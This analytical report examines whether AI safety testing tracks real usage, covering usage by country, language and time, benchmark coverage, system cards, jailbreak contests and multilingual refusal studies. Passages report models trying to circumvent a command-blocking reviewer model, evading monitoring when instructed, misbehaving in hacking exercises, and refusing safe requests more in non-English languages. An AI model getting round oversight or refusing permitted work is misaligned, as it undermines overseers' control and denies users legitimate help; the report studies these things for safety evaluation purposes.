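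That 48 percent compares rates of use per person and is not a share of conversations. Israel therefore counts for almost twice as much as the United States, although the August 2025 sample contained 19 times as many American conversations as Israeli ones. Comparing use with testing requires the conversation counts.

Places that use AI less don't necessarily use it for unusual things. Coding made up more than half of use in India, against about a third worldwide. Appel and colleagues think early adopters in countries with low use concentrate on technical work, though the pattern across countries was noisy. In Brazil, translation was 6.4 times as common as it was worldwide, and legal help was five times as common. Anthropic found that people in poorer countries use AI relatively more for school and people in richer ones relatively more for leisure, and it cites a similar result from Microsoft.

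Rare tasks are more likely to be missing from a single country's data than from the worldwide data. Nigeria supplied 0.7 percent of the August 2025 sample, or about 7,000 conversations, so any task that made up less than about 0.2 percent of Nigerian use fell below the minimum of 15 conversations. Worldwide, a task needed only 0.0015 percent of use to be included. The sample contained no conversations from 25 countries and territories, including Tonga and Samoa, and Anthropic can't tell whether people there never use Claude or use it too little to show up.

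Country figures are also a poor substitute for language figures. Nigerians write in English, Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and many other languages, so the 7,000 conversations don't show how often people write to Claude in Yoruba.

Over half of active ChatGPT users now write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). On OpenRouter, by contrast, English accounted for more than 80 percent of tokens. Among languages with at least a million active ChatGPT users in June 2026, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had grown fastest in share of users since 2023. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the total number of ChatGPT users at more than a billion, so a language with a million users has a share of 0.1 percent at most. Burmese is a low-resource language, meaning that little text in it is available for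 training, yet it has at least a million ChatGPT users.

That comparison leaves out languages with fewer than a million users. OpenAI also assigns each person to the language they write in most often, so someone who writes mostly in English but asks about a family illness in Yoruba counts as an English user. If many bilingual people do this, the figures will understate the share of traffic in small languages.

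### Traffic by hour and season

Until 2026 Anthropic based each edition of its index on a single week. For the June 2026 edition it sampled conversations continuously, which showed that the mix of uses changed a lot over time. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They remained about as common on the 15th and fell sharply on the 16th.

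Suppose tax questions make up 0.5 percent of conversations in May. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would then contain about 50 of them in May and about 400 on 14 April. If the model handled them all correctly, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its failure rate at 6 percent for the May sample and 0.75 percent for the April sample. A developer that sampled only in May would have only the looser bound for the week when the most people rely on tax advice, and it couldn't tell from the May data that use peaks then.

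Use also varies by day of the week and time of day. Personal use rises from about 35 percent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 percent at weekends, when requests for emotional support, medical information and investment advice are also more common. Requests for recipes are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, and people ask for help with sleep most often around 5 a.m.

New features can permanently change how people use AI. Internet-based research grew ninetyfold within months, from 0.003 percent of Claude.ai use to 0.27 percent by August 2025, after Anthropic added a research mode. OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026, and creating or analysing images and other media has since reached 7.8 percent of ChatGPT messages overall and more than 10 percent in Brazil and Colombia. Developers test a model before release, when they can only guess at the uses that the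 release will create.

### Small shares of a very large number

OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users might be in a mental health crisis in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). In a given week, about 0.15 percent of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares represent roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. The two groups may overlap.

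The shares of messages were even smaller, about 0.05 percent for suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01 percent for psychosis or mania. A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about five of the first kind and one of the second. One message is far too few to judge how a model treats people with delusions, even though there may be half a million such people a week.

These estimates are rough. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the numbers considerably. If 0.07 percent of users truly had psychosis or mania, a classifier that wrongly flagged one in a thousand unaffected users would produce more false alarms than there were real cases. A classifier that missed people who hide their distress would make the estimates too low. Signs in a conversation are also not a diagnosis, and OpenAI did not claim that ChatGPT had caused the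 symptoms.

Broad categories can conceal this kind of use. The 2025 study put 1.9 percent of ChatGPT conversations under relationships, feelings and personal reflection, a share its researchers called "fairly small", according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*. If the same share applied to messages, that would be about 48 million a day. An adviser to teenagers and an attacker looking for vulnerable people would both care about a small part of that category, and a table of topics doesn't show how large that part is.

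### What the public figures leave out

OpenAI's regular figures cover only accounts that individuals manage. They exclude business accounts and Codex, so they probably understate business and technical use, as OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) acknowledges. They also exclude education products, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). Anthropic's developer-interface sample excludes customers who reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services. A hospital or bank that uses a model through one of these excluded routes could generate a lot of traffic that none of these figures include.

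Some of the exclusions remove people a safety tester would want to know about. Appel and colleagues sampled only Claude.ai conversations that Anthropic had not flagged as possible safety violations. OpenAI's language and regional figures omit users under 18, and its analysis of how people's use changes over time omits users it has banned. Removing abusive traffic makes sense in a study of the economy, but the remaining data is a poor guide to how often people try to misuse a model. Some abuse may also remain in the data. Utah had the second-highest use per person in the United States in August 2025, and Anthropic found that a notable part of the state's traffic appeared to come from possible coordinated abuse.

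Outside researchers can rarely check any of this. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says that data on real use is concentrated in a handful of laboratories and that public collections of conversations, such as WildChat, are skewed towards casual use. Anthropic has run a pilot in which three outside groups designed studies of Claude conversations, but Anthropic's staff collected the data.

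Nobody has comparable records for open-weight models that people run on their own computers. OpenRouter's logs cover only the requests that pass through its service. A company may run a model privately to keep medical records confidential, and a criminal may do so to avoid detection, so private use could differ from logged use in ways that matter for safety. The model's developer can't count or replay private conversations, or notice when they go wrong.

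## Does testing effort follow use?

Outsiders can rarely count both safety tests and conversations for the same contexts, so researchers have made partial counts. They have sorted benchmark tasks by type of work, outside studies by model, research papers by subject, and test questions by type of risk. System cards also record what a developer chose to test before a release.

### Benchmarks and types of work

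An agent is an AI system that acts in an environment such as a web browser, observes the result and acts again. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agent benchmarks resemble the work people do. The researchers gathered 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks and used GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to match tasks to occupations in O*NET, the US catalogue that Anthropic also uses to classify conversations.

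The benchmarks focus overwhelmingly on computer and mathematical work, mainly programming, which provides 7.6 percent of US employment. Management accounted for 1.4 percent of the matched examples, architecture and engineering for 0.7 percent, and legal work for 0.3 percent. Physical labour can't explain these low shares, because people in these occupations do most of their work on computers (88 percent of tasks in management, 71 percent in architecture and engineering, and 70 percent in law).

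These percentages come from a sample of 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks. To save money, Wang and colleagues drew tasks from each benchmark in batches of five and stopped once new batches added almost no new types of work. One task can involve several types of work, so the sample produced 19,179 matches between tasks and types of work. Only about 60 of those were for legal work. The sampling also reduced the weight of the largest benchmarks. Three very large benchmarks contain two-thirds of all the tasks but supplied only 14 percent of the sample, so a benchmark with 12,251 similar shopping tasks counted for no more than one with a few hundred varied tasks. That makes sense in a study of variety, but a count of every task would give different percentages.

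Employment is also the wrong measure for judging whether testing follows use, because many workers hardly use AI. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 35 percent of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026, almost five times their share of employment, and programming dominates OpenRouter's traffic. Coding is under 5 percent of ChatGPT requests, but people who build on a developer interface are closer to the users these benchmarks are designed for. The emphasis on programming looks much less odd when compared with that traffic. The 0.3 percent for legal work is low relative to use only if legal tasks make up a larger share of what people ask agents to do. They probably do, but Wang and colleagues measured jobs and wages, not use.

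Even a close match between benchmarks and use would be hard to interpret, because use might follow testing. Developers train agents on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain, so a programming benchmark may lead to better programming agents, which then attract more programmers. Comparing dates could show whether benchmark tasks in an area usually increase before or after traffic grows. Wang and colleagues pooled benchmarks from several years, so their results can't show which came first.

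The benchmarks also test ability rather than safety. A set of legal tasks can show that an agent overlooks a clause in a contract, but it may not check whether the agent emailed the contract to the wrong person. Developers sometimes test safety separately. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI tested the model in simulated workplace software for email, project management and sales, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the rate of unwanted outcomes, such as unauthorised payments and leaked data, was 3.0 percent under the default instructions, compared with 8.0 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A shortage of ability benchmarks for office work is therefore weak evidence that safety testing is thin there.

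### Outside scrutiny of popular models

Whole models can also be rarely used. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2026), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues read 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They looked for evaluations of seven subjects, including bias, sensitive content, privacy and environmental impact, and scored each subject from 0 (no mention) to 3 (enough detail to interpret the result). They also interviewed ten people at companies and non-profits that develop models.

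Outsiders evaluated American models most often and Chinese models second. Reuel and colleagues think this is mainly because these models are popular, and they warn of a blind spot around less prominent ones. They acknowledge that their sampling favoured highly visible models, which may contribute to the pattern, but maintain that the effect is clear even so.

The explanation is plausible, but Reuel and colleagues had no reliable traffic figures for closed models, because developers rarely disclose them. A model's country of origin is a crude substitute. Outside researchers might also pick an American model because earlier papers used it, which makes results easier to compare, or because its developer offers convenient access. Researchers with these habits would also test obscure models less, but for reasons that have little to do with how many people use them.

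The detail in developers' own reports doesn't closely follow popularity. OpenAI, with more than a billion users, scored an average of 0.74 across the seven subjects. Google averaged 1.30, but Cohere, a much smaller company, averaged 1.0, and BigScience, a research collaboration, averaged 0.86. Reporting on bias also became less detailed while use of AI was growing. The average score for bias fell from 1.5 in the first quarter of 2023 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025. It rose to 1.09 in the next quarter, but that sample contained only 11 models. A low score may mean that a company ran no test or that it ran one and didn't publish the result.

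Outside evaluations were far more detailed than developers' reports, averaging 2.64 against 0.77. Part of that difference probably comes from the method. Reuel and colleagues searched for outside studies on each subject, so the studies they found would nearly always cover it, whereas a developer's report scored zero on every subject it left out.

### Common uses with little research

Heavy use doesn't guarantee research either. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 generative AI papers published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for terms related to medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and other areas where AI could do serious harm in everyday use. Papers with these terms made up 4 percent of the companies' output and 6 percent of the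 universities', with each paper credited to institutions in proportion to their share of its authors.

Companies produced the equivalent of 9 papers on medicine and 8 on misinformation, while universities produced 53 on each. Companies came closest to universities on factual accuracy, with 24 papers against 28, though universities published 2.3 times as many papers overall. Only 22 papers dealt with AI's influence on behaviour, and none covered addiction or relationships with chatbots.

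People routinely ask chatbots about their health and money, so if research followed use, there should be a good deal of it on medicine and finance. These figures are evidence against traffic being the main influence on what researchers choose to study.

The 4 and 6 percent figures are rough, however. A search for terms such as "hospital" and "clinician" may miss a paper that mentions only patients. The figures are also shares of all generative AI research, and only about a quarter of the medical papers were about safety or reliability. More importantly, Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, where companies report much of their testing, and a company can test a subject extensively without publishing research papers on it. The GPT-6 Astra card, for example, has results for four versions of HealthBench, a test of medical answers, and for simulated conversations about mental health, self-harm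 and emotional reliance.

### Rare requests that get heavy testing

Testing for biological and chemical weapons risks is the clearest counterexample to the idea that effort follows traffic. Requests for help with these weapons must be a tiny part of ordinary use, but the public figures can't show how tiny because Anthropic's 2025 sample of Claude.ai left out conversations the company had flagged as possible violations. Requests for help with cyberattacks are harder to separate from common use, because a programmer who wants to fix a security flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it may ask nearly the same question.

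The table counts tests with separately reported results in five parts of the GPT-6 Astra card: model safety, robustness, health, factual errors and alignment. It leaves out the tests of dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity, so it understates OpenAI's testing effort in those two fields.

| Subject | Tests |
|---|---|
| Deception, ignored restrictions and other unwanted actions by the model | 11 |
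| Harmful requests and needless refusals | 5 |
| Medical answers | 4 |
| Mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance | 3 |
| Prompt injection (instructions planted in material the model reads, or attempts to override its developer's instructions) | 3 |
| Jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) | 2 |
| Users under 18 | 1 |
| Factual errors | 1 |

Other reasonable ways of counting could give different totals. I counted the four versions of HealthBench as four tests, but the test for users under 18 as one, although it covers six categories. The tests also vary widely in size. One replayed 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, while another used 1,810 attacks from a public competition.

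Rare and severe subjects are prominent even when the ability tests are excluded. One of the two jailbreak tests uses a fixed set of attacks covering biology, violence and cybersecurity. Two of the 11 tests of unwanted actions take place in difficult hacking exercises. OpenAI built one of these tests after its earlier models misbehaved during such exercises, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute built the other after models attacked real open-source software projects.

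OpenAI also judged Astra to be its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber ability, meaning that with suitable tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company responded with encryption, tighter access and monitoring of all internal work in which the model uses tools. Those measures applied before the public had sent the model any requests, so traffic can't have been the reason for them.

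OpenAI also gives specialised products their own documents. In late November 2026, the list of updates on its *Deployment safety* page included a system card for GPT-6 Cyber, which presumably has far fewer users than ChatGPT. The list did not yet include a card for GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model released earlier that month.

Anthropic has divided a product in two because of the same risks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one underlying model with two levels of safeguards. Fable is available for general use and won't carry out certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. In the next version, organisations that want Mythos for cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for access, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, goes through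 the new version's system card chapter by chapter. After a summary of training, the card covers evaluations under Anthropic's policy for severe risks, including biological threats, and then devotes a chapter to cybersecurity. Safeguards against everyday harmful requests come after both. Chapter order is only a hint about effort, but this order is hard to reconcile with allocating testing by traffic.

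Outside testers have similar priorities. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a public record of one security company's tests, with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan sorts its tests into nine risk areas and classes four of them as catastrophic: chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It has tested 54 models for resistance to requests about chemical weapons and 54 for biological weapons, but only 20 for how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating affects far more users than weapons requests do. (Testing agents over whole tasks probably takes longer than sending them single prompts, so cost may account for some of the difference.)

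Gray Swan and OpenAI are not entirely independent sources, because Gray Swan also supplied one of the prompt-injection tests in the Astra card. The tracker covers other developers' models too. In early December 2026 it listed 16 results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and eight for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which was released at about the same time. Two models from very large companies can therefore get quite different amounts of outside testing, at least in their first weeks.

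Much of the attack material comes from Gray Swan's public competitions, which have paid more than $1 million in prizes. In its November 2026 contest, about 4,500 people made 5.7 million attempts to break models' safeguards, and 2.8 percent succeeded. Entrants work on whatever the prizes reward, so contest designers can direct a great deal of effort to a subject that users almost never raise.

Heavy testing hasn't made these areas safe. On Gray Swan's benchmark, single attempts to get help with chemical weapons got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 1.4 percent of the time and Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7 percent of the time. These were deliberate attacks, so the rates don't describe ordinary conversations, but an attacker can try more than once.

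### What public benchmarks left out

The public benchmarks that developers commonly cited in 2025 had few questions about severe risks. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for "systemic" risks, and an accompanying Code of Practice lists relevant abilities and tendencies. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a Google model to check 194,955 benchmark questions against that list. They found no questions about evading human oversight, self-replication, self-improvement or doing AI research. They found five on autonomy, 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 31 on cyberattacks.

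The zeros are due in large part to the choice of benchmarks. All the questions came from six benchmarks. MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, supplied 59 percent, and a test of social bias supplied another 30 percent. Neither was designed to detect self-replication. Prandi and colleagues left out SecureBio, a biology test, though they noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported results on it.

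Some of the non-zero counts are too high. The classifier counted most MMLU questions as tests of hallucination, because a model that gets a factual question wrong has produced a false statement. Most of the 813 questions on "misalignment with human intent" came from philosophy exams and tested knowledge of ethical theories. A model could answer all of them correctly and still ignore its user's instructions. *Bench-2-CoP* is therefore good evidence that popular benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning can't replace safety tests, but poor evidence about how much safety testing developers did.

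Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) have since built the Systemic Risk Index, a public set of tests for the Code's four systemic risks, described in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. They selected 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and ran them on 18 models. They also varied each item by rewording the request, changing its tone or framing, asking the model to reconsider, or embedding the request in a realistic job with documents and a conversation history.

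The table compares the two projects. Its last column covers only the answers that two AI graders both scored. This leaves out the multiple-choice answers, which Emmerson and colleagues graded by fixed rules, so the column only approximates the balance of the tests.

| Systemic risk | Questions in *Bench-2-CoP* | Share of all questions | Answers with two AI grades in the Systemic Risk Index | Share of those answers |
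|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 6,605 | 55% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | 1,884 | 16% |
| Cyberattack | 1,595 | 0.8% | 3,000 | 25% |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 550 | 5% |

Loss of control is still the smallest group. Emmerson and colleagues say coverage is uneven, and the index can include only risks that already have a suitable published benchmark. Their human checker judged that the rewriting had preserved the original harm in 83 percent of sampled cases, but in only 67 percent of those for manipulation, so manipulation, the largest group, may be the least reliable.

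The index has an average score and a worst-case score, which uses only the model's lowest result across the wordings of each item. The worst-case scores were 14 to 37 points lower than the averages. Some of that gap would appear even if wording made no difference, because the lowest of several results is usually below their average. For example, a model that had an independent 88 percent chance of passing each of five versions of an item would pass all five only 53 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 had an average of 88 and a worst-case score of 73, well above 53. If the grades are close to pass or fail, most of its failures must have been on items that it failed in several versions. Testers would learn more about such a model from new items than from rewording old ones.

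Companies have also developed private tests of the abilities that *Bench-2-CoP* found missing. OpenAI tested how models react when a second model that reviews risky commands blocks one. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5 percent of runs, usually with a similar command, while Astra never did. In other tests, Astra could sometimes evade monitoring when OpenAI told it to. These tests don't appear in public question sets, and outsiders can't rerun them from the system cards.

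### Why testers choose what they choose

Ease of measurement is a good explanation for the emphasis on programming. Software can run an agent's code and check the result within seconds, whereas the results of a management decision may take months to appear, and experts may still disagree about them. Wang and colleagues attribute the emphasis more to "methodological convenience" than to employment or economic value. Convenience would also explain why the benchmarks in *Bench-2-CoP* were full of exam questions, which come with answer keys. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that sensitive content gets more attention partly because it is easier to define and measure than other social effects.

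Convenience doesn't explain weapons testing well. Checking whether a model refuses is easy, but judging whether its answer would help someone build a weapon takes specialists. Severity explains it better, since a single successful attack could kill many people. Strauss and colleagues criticize companies for turning towards hypothetical disasters and away from harms that are already happening, a shift they attribute to concern about existential risk and commercial incentives. A developer could answer that testing for a disaster is only useful before it happens. But severity doesn't explain why only 9 company papers dealt with medicine, where bad advice can also kill.

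Companies' concern for their reputations probably explains some of the difference. Interviewees told Reuel and colleagues that companies worry about toxic output because it could embarrass them, and one said companies play down bias in the current political climate. Anyone can recognize an offensive reply from a screenshot, but a gradual increase in someone's dependence on a chatbot is much harder to show. Concern about reputation can also lead companies to publish less without testing less. Another interviewee said companies leave out environmental impacts because they don't want to look bad.

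The law may also direct effort to rare subjects, because the EU's Code selects risks by potential harm rather than by how often users raise them. Gray Swan's four catastrophic areas overlap heavily with the Code's four systemic risks. But the final Code came out in July 2025, and company research was already concentrating on alignment and pre-release testing by March 2025, when Strauss and colleagues' sample ended. The Code can't have started that trend, although companies may have prepared for the Code before it was published.

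Lawsuits may influence testing more than regulation does in some areas. Strauss and colleagues describe cases against Character.ai, a company whose chatbots play characters, over claims that bots encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic attachments to them. By September 2026 OpenAI was testing for emotional reliance among both adults and teenagers. Legal risk, bad publicity, concern for users and the large number of ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal intent are all reasons to test more in this area, so counting tests can't show which of them led to the testing.

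One developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations tend to go ahead if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Ten interviews can't establish how common that attitude is, but the remark suggests that traffic could affect testing through revenue. A customer who might buy access for 50,000 employees can ask for evidence that a model is safe for their work, but a small charity usually can't.

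The weapons tests show that testing effort does not always follow traffic. Testers could still follow a narrower rule, starting with the busiest contexts among those where failures do similar harm. OpenAI's card contains plenty of medical testing, so the mismatch between medical use and published papers does not contradict this rule. A proper check would count the tests of, say, a common and a rare type of medical question that are equally dangerous to get wrong. If the narrower rule holds, the neglected contexts would be those with little traffic and moderate harm, especially where answers are hard to grade and there is no legal or press attention.

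Traffic also affects testing indirectly, because developers build tests from real conversations. OpenAI's main set of difficult prompts comes from cases in production where its models had not yet given ideal responses, and its test of factual accuracy uses conversations in which users reported an error. The number of reports from a context is roughly

reports = traffic × error rate × share of errors that users report

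Suppose the model makes an error in 1 percent of conversations and users report 1 percent of those errors. A context with 900,000 conversations a day would yield 90 reports a day, while one with 1,000 would yield one every ten days. The smaller context would take about 2.7 years to supply 100 test cases, and longer if its users were less able to recognise mistakes, for example because they were patients rather than doctors. Its test set, if built from user reports, could therefore stay nearly empty even if nobody at the company decided to neglect it.

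Severity also doesn't explain every choice of what to test within a heavily tested subject. Instructions for making a poison are equally dangerous in Yoruba and in English, but testing in a new language requires setup work, so it is easier to add more English tests. A subject can therefore have thousands of tests but very few in most of the languages people could use to ask about it.

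## Are models less safe in languages few of their users write?

A model's safety is easier to compare across languages than across most other deployment contexts, because researchers can give the model the same request, well translated, in each language. For example, they can compare its answers in English, which testers cover heavily, and Javanese, which they hardly cover. Legal and medical questions, by contrast, differ in difficulty and in what counts as a harmful answer, so a model that fails more often on one may just have had a harder test.

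Researchers usually classify languages by how much training text exists, not by traffic. Bengali has more than 200 million speakers, over three times as many as Italian, yet researchers class it as low-resource and Italian as high-resource. Burmese is also low-resource but has at least a million ChatGPT users, while Finnish has plenty of text online but only about five million speakers. The safety studies contain no traffic figures, so they help answer this question only to the extent that languages with little training text also get little testing and little traffic.

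### English dominates the tests

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong et al., 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers on language-model safety from five years of Association for Computational Linguistics proceedings. The vast majority dealt with English. Mandarin, the second most studied language, had about a tenth as much research, and the imbalance had grown over time. Papers usually studied non-English languages in groups rather than individually.

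Safety datasets are similarly skewed toward English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by Röttger and colleagues, which found that 113 of 144 safety datasets, or 78 percent, were only in English. Over half of active ChatGPT users write mainly in other languages, so English appears to have a much larger share of public tests than of ChatGPT's users. (The two shares aren't strictly comparable, because a dataset with 50 prompts counts as much as one with 50,000.) This gives some support to the claim that testing effort is uneven, but traffic can't be the whole explanation, because the neglected languages include widely used ones such as Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic.

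A dataset can also list a language but provide very little testing in it. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) audits 21 resources for Hausa, Swahili and French. It warns that a dataset advertised as having 14 languages and 20,000 examples may contain only a few hundred machine-translated prompts in a low-resource language, checked by one person. Developers' model cards often list the languages in which they evaluated a model, and readers may assume that the tests in each language were as rigorous as those in English. Readers can't confirm this without knowing how many prompts were used, who wrote them and who judged the answers.

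The same applies to guard models, separate programs that screen requests and answers for harm. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), one guard model covers 17 languages and another 119, but their multilingual training data relies heavily on machine translation from English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers and found fewer safety benchmarks for African languages than for languages of other regions.

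Safety work is starting to cover more languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) presents more than a million checked safety prompts in 44 languages. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a joint exercise with other governments that translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes that exercise and treats weak language coverage as a gap in tests for weapons and hacking risks too.

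### One request in ten languages

Researchers found in 2023 that a leading model refused harmful requests less reliably in low-resource languages than in English, and in many later papers researchers expected the same of other models. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests that expectation on a much larger scale, with mixed results.

Zhang and colleagues used MultiJail, a public set of 315 requests, each in English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They gave every version ten times to 61 model configurations, collecting about 1.9 million answers. The configurations were only 16 models, run at different settings for how randomly they pick words: six from Google, four from xAI (the company behind Grok), three from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Most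 were small, cheap versions such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and all are now well behind the best models on the market.

GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, graded the answers. In a sample of 300 answers, it agreed with one human grader on 93 percent and with another on 97 percent. Across all ten languages, the configurations' failure rates ranged from 2.3 to 28.1 percent.

A raw failure rate combines several causes. The model may be unsafe in general, the language may be hard for it, or one request may be unusually hard in one language. Zhang and colleagues separated these with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates pupils' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. In their version,

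P(safe answer) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50 percent. The model's general safety is θ, and δ is how much safer or less safe that model is in the language concerned. The request's difficulty in English is β. The language adds γ to the difficulty of every request, and τ is any further difficulty that this particular request has in this language. A high α means that the request separates safe models sharply from unsafe ones. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

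Suppose a request has the average α of 2.72 and a β of zero. A configuration with the average θ of 0.92 would answer it safely in English 92 percent of the time. Grok's non-reasoning configurations, which answer without working through the problem first, had an average θ of −0.36, so at that average they would answer it safely 27 percent of the time. If the request had a τ of 1 in Swahili, and δ and γ were zero, the configuration with the average θ would answer it safely in Swahili 45 percent of the time. A plain failure rate would reflect that drop but wouldn't show that it came from one request.

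Adding 1 to a language's γ and subtracting 1 from every τ in that language leaves the formula's predictions unchanged, so nobody could tell from the answers alone whether the language or the individual requests were harder. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues chose 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages, held their τ close to zero, and assumed that most other τ values were small. They acknowledge that their way of choosing the 40 is a rule of thumb, but their most surprising finding doesn't depend on that method because it is visible in the raw failure rates.

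### Where English came out worst

English had the highest failure rate of the ten languages in 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Anthropic. English was not the worst language for any of OpenAI's 12 or Google's 24 configurations, and OpenAI's often failed most in Swahili or Javanese.

The 22 configurations are not independent evidence, since different settings of one model behave much alike. When Zhang and colleagues used one configuration per model, English was worst for 6 of the 16 models. If there were no real differences between the ten languages, English would be worst for one or two models by chance. Six is well above that, but four of the 16 models are Groks, which probably share much of their training.

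The difference was large for Grok, whose configurations gave unsafe answers to 22.0 percent of the English requests, 15.4 percent of the Javanese, 14.7 percent of the Swahili and 12.3 percent of the Bengali. The non-reasoning configurations failed 35.4 percent of the time in English and 18.8 percent in Bengali. DeepSeek's overall failure rate was about 3 percent, so its reversal matters much less in practice.

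Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on part of XSafety, another multilingual test set, with six new languages and 53 of the configurations. English was again worst in 22, but eight of OpenAI's configurations had replaced eight of Grok's in that group. The reversal is therefore not limited to one set of prompts or one company, but a tester who used only one of these sets could easily draw the wrong conclusion about a particular model.

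Nobody has explained why some models do worst in English. Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies may have balanced helpfulness and safety differently. They read 300 pairs of answers from these models and found detailed, compliant answers in English alongside short refusals in the low-resource language.

### When a refusal isn't a sign of safety

A model can't do much harm with a request it doesn't understand. *The Language Barrier* (Shen et al., 2024) found that GPT-4 gave relevant answers to about 80 percent of requests in low-resource languages, compared with almost all in high-resource ones. If Grok didn't understand Bengali, its low rate of safety failures in that language would be weak evidence that its safeguards work.

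Zhang and colleagues checked this by having another model search Grok's answers for signs that it hadn't understood, such as a request for a translation. The model found them in about 4 percent of answers in Javanese and less than 2 percent in Swahili, Bengali and English. With those answers removed, the failure rate was 22.3 percent in English, 16.1 percent in Javanese, 15.0 percent in Swahili and 12.5 percent in Bengali, so the reversal remained.

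The check is good evidence that Grok wasn't confused by the prompts, but it counted every refusal as understanding. A model that recognised one alarming word and refused without following the rest would have passed. MultiJail also has no matching set of harmless requests to show whether a model refuses more requests of every kind in a given language.

A model can refuse safe requests more often in other languages than in English. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) compares two small open-weight models on the same items in 12 languages. One of them refused harmful requests at a fairly steady rate across languages, but it also refused 6.4 percent of safe requests in English and between 13.0 and 23.7 percent in the other languages. On a test of only harmful requests, that model would look about equally safe in every language, even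 though it served people worse in languages other than English.

Poor comprehension was a bigger problem in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), which covers Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Aya 101, a model trained on African languages, had the highest failure rate in English of the models tested, at 60 percent, but understood only 28 percent of the Yoruba prompts. Most of the models understood Yoruba poorly, which lowered the measured success rate of attacks in that language. If a model seems safer in Yoruba than in English because it understands less, the difference is likely to disappear as models get better at Yoruba, and failures could then emerge in a language where models had earlier passed safety tests.

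### Faults in the translations

MultiJail presents its prompts as the work of native translators. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers check 945 of them in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. The checkers rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable faults in another 66, so about 11 percent had problems. Nobody did the same check for Swahili or Javanese, which had the largest share of requests that were harder than in English.

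Mistranslation can make a model look less safe than it is. In Bengali, a request about stealing a car became one about warming a car. Models often answered the mistranslated request, and the grader often marked the answer unsafe. The car-theft request had the largest τ values in the experiment, in several languages. Bad translations are a good explanation for some extreme cases, but across all requests, translation quality explained only about 1 percent of the variation in τ.

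Even a perfect translation may not be an equivalent test. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers to review 30 well-translated requests with extreme τ values, and the speakers saw a cultural mismatch in 12 of them. Some requests mentioned American institutions such as the FBI or Social Security numbers, which mean less to someone in Thailand or Bangladesh. The sample was small, and the speakers knew only three of the languages.

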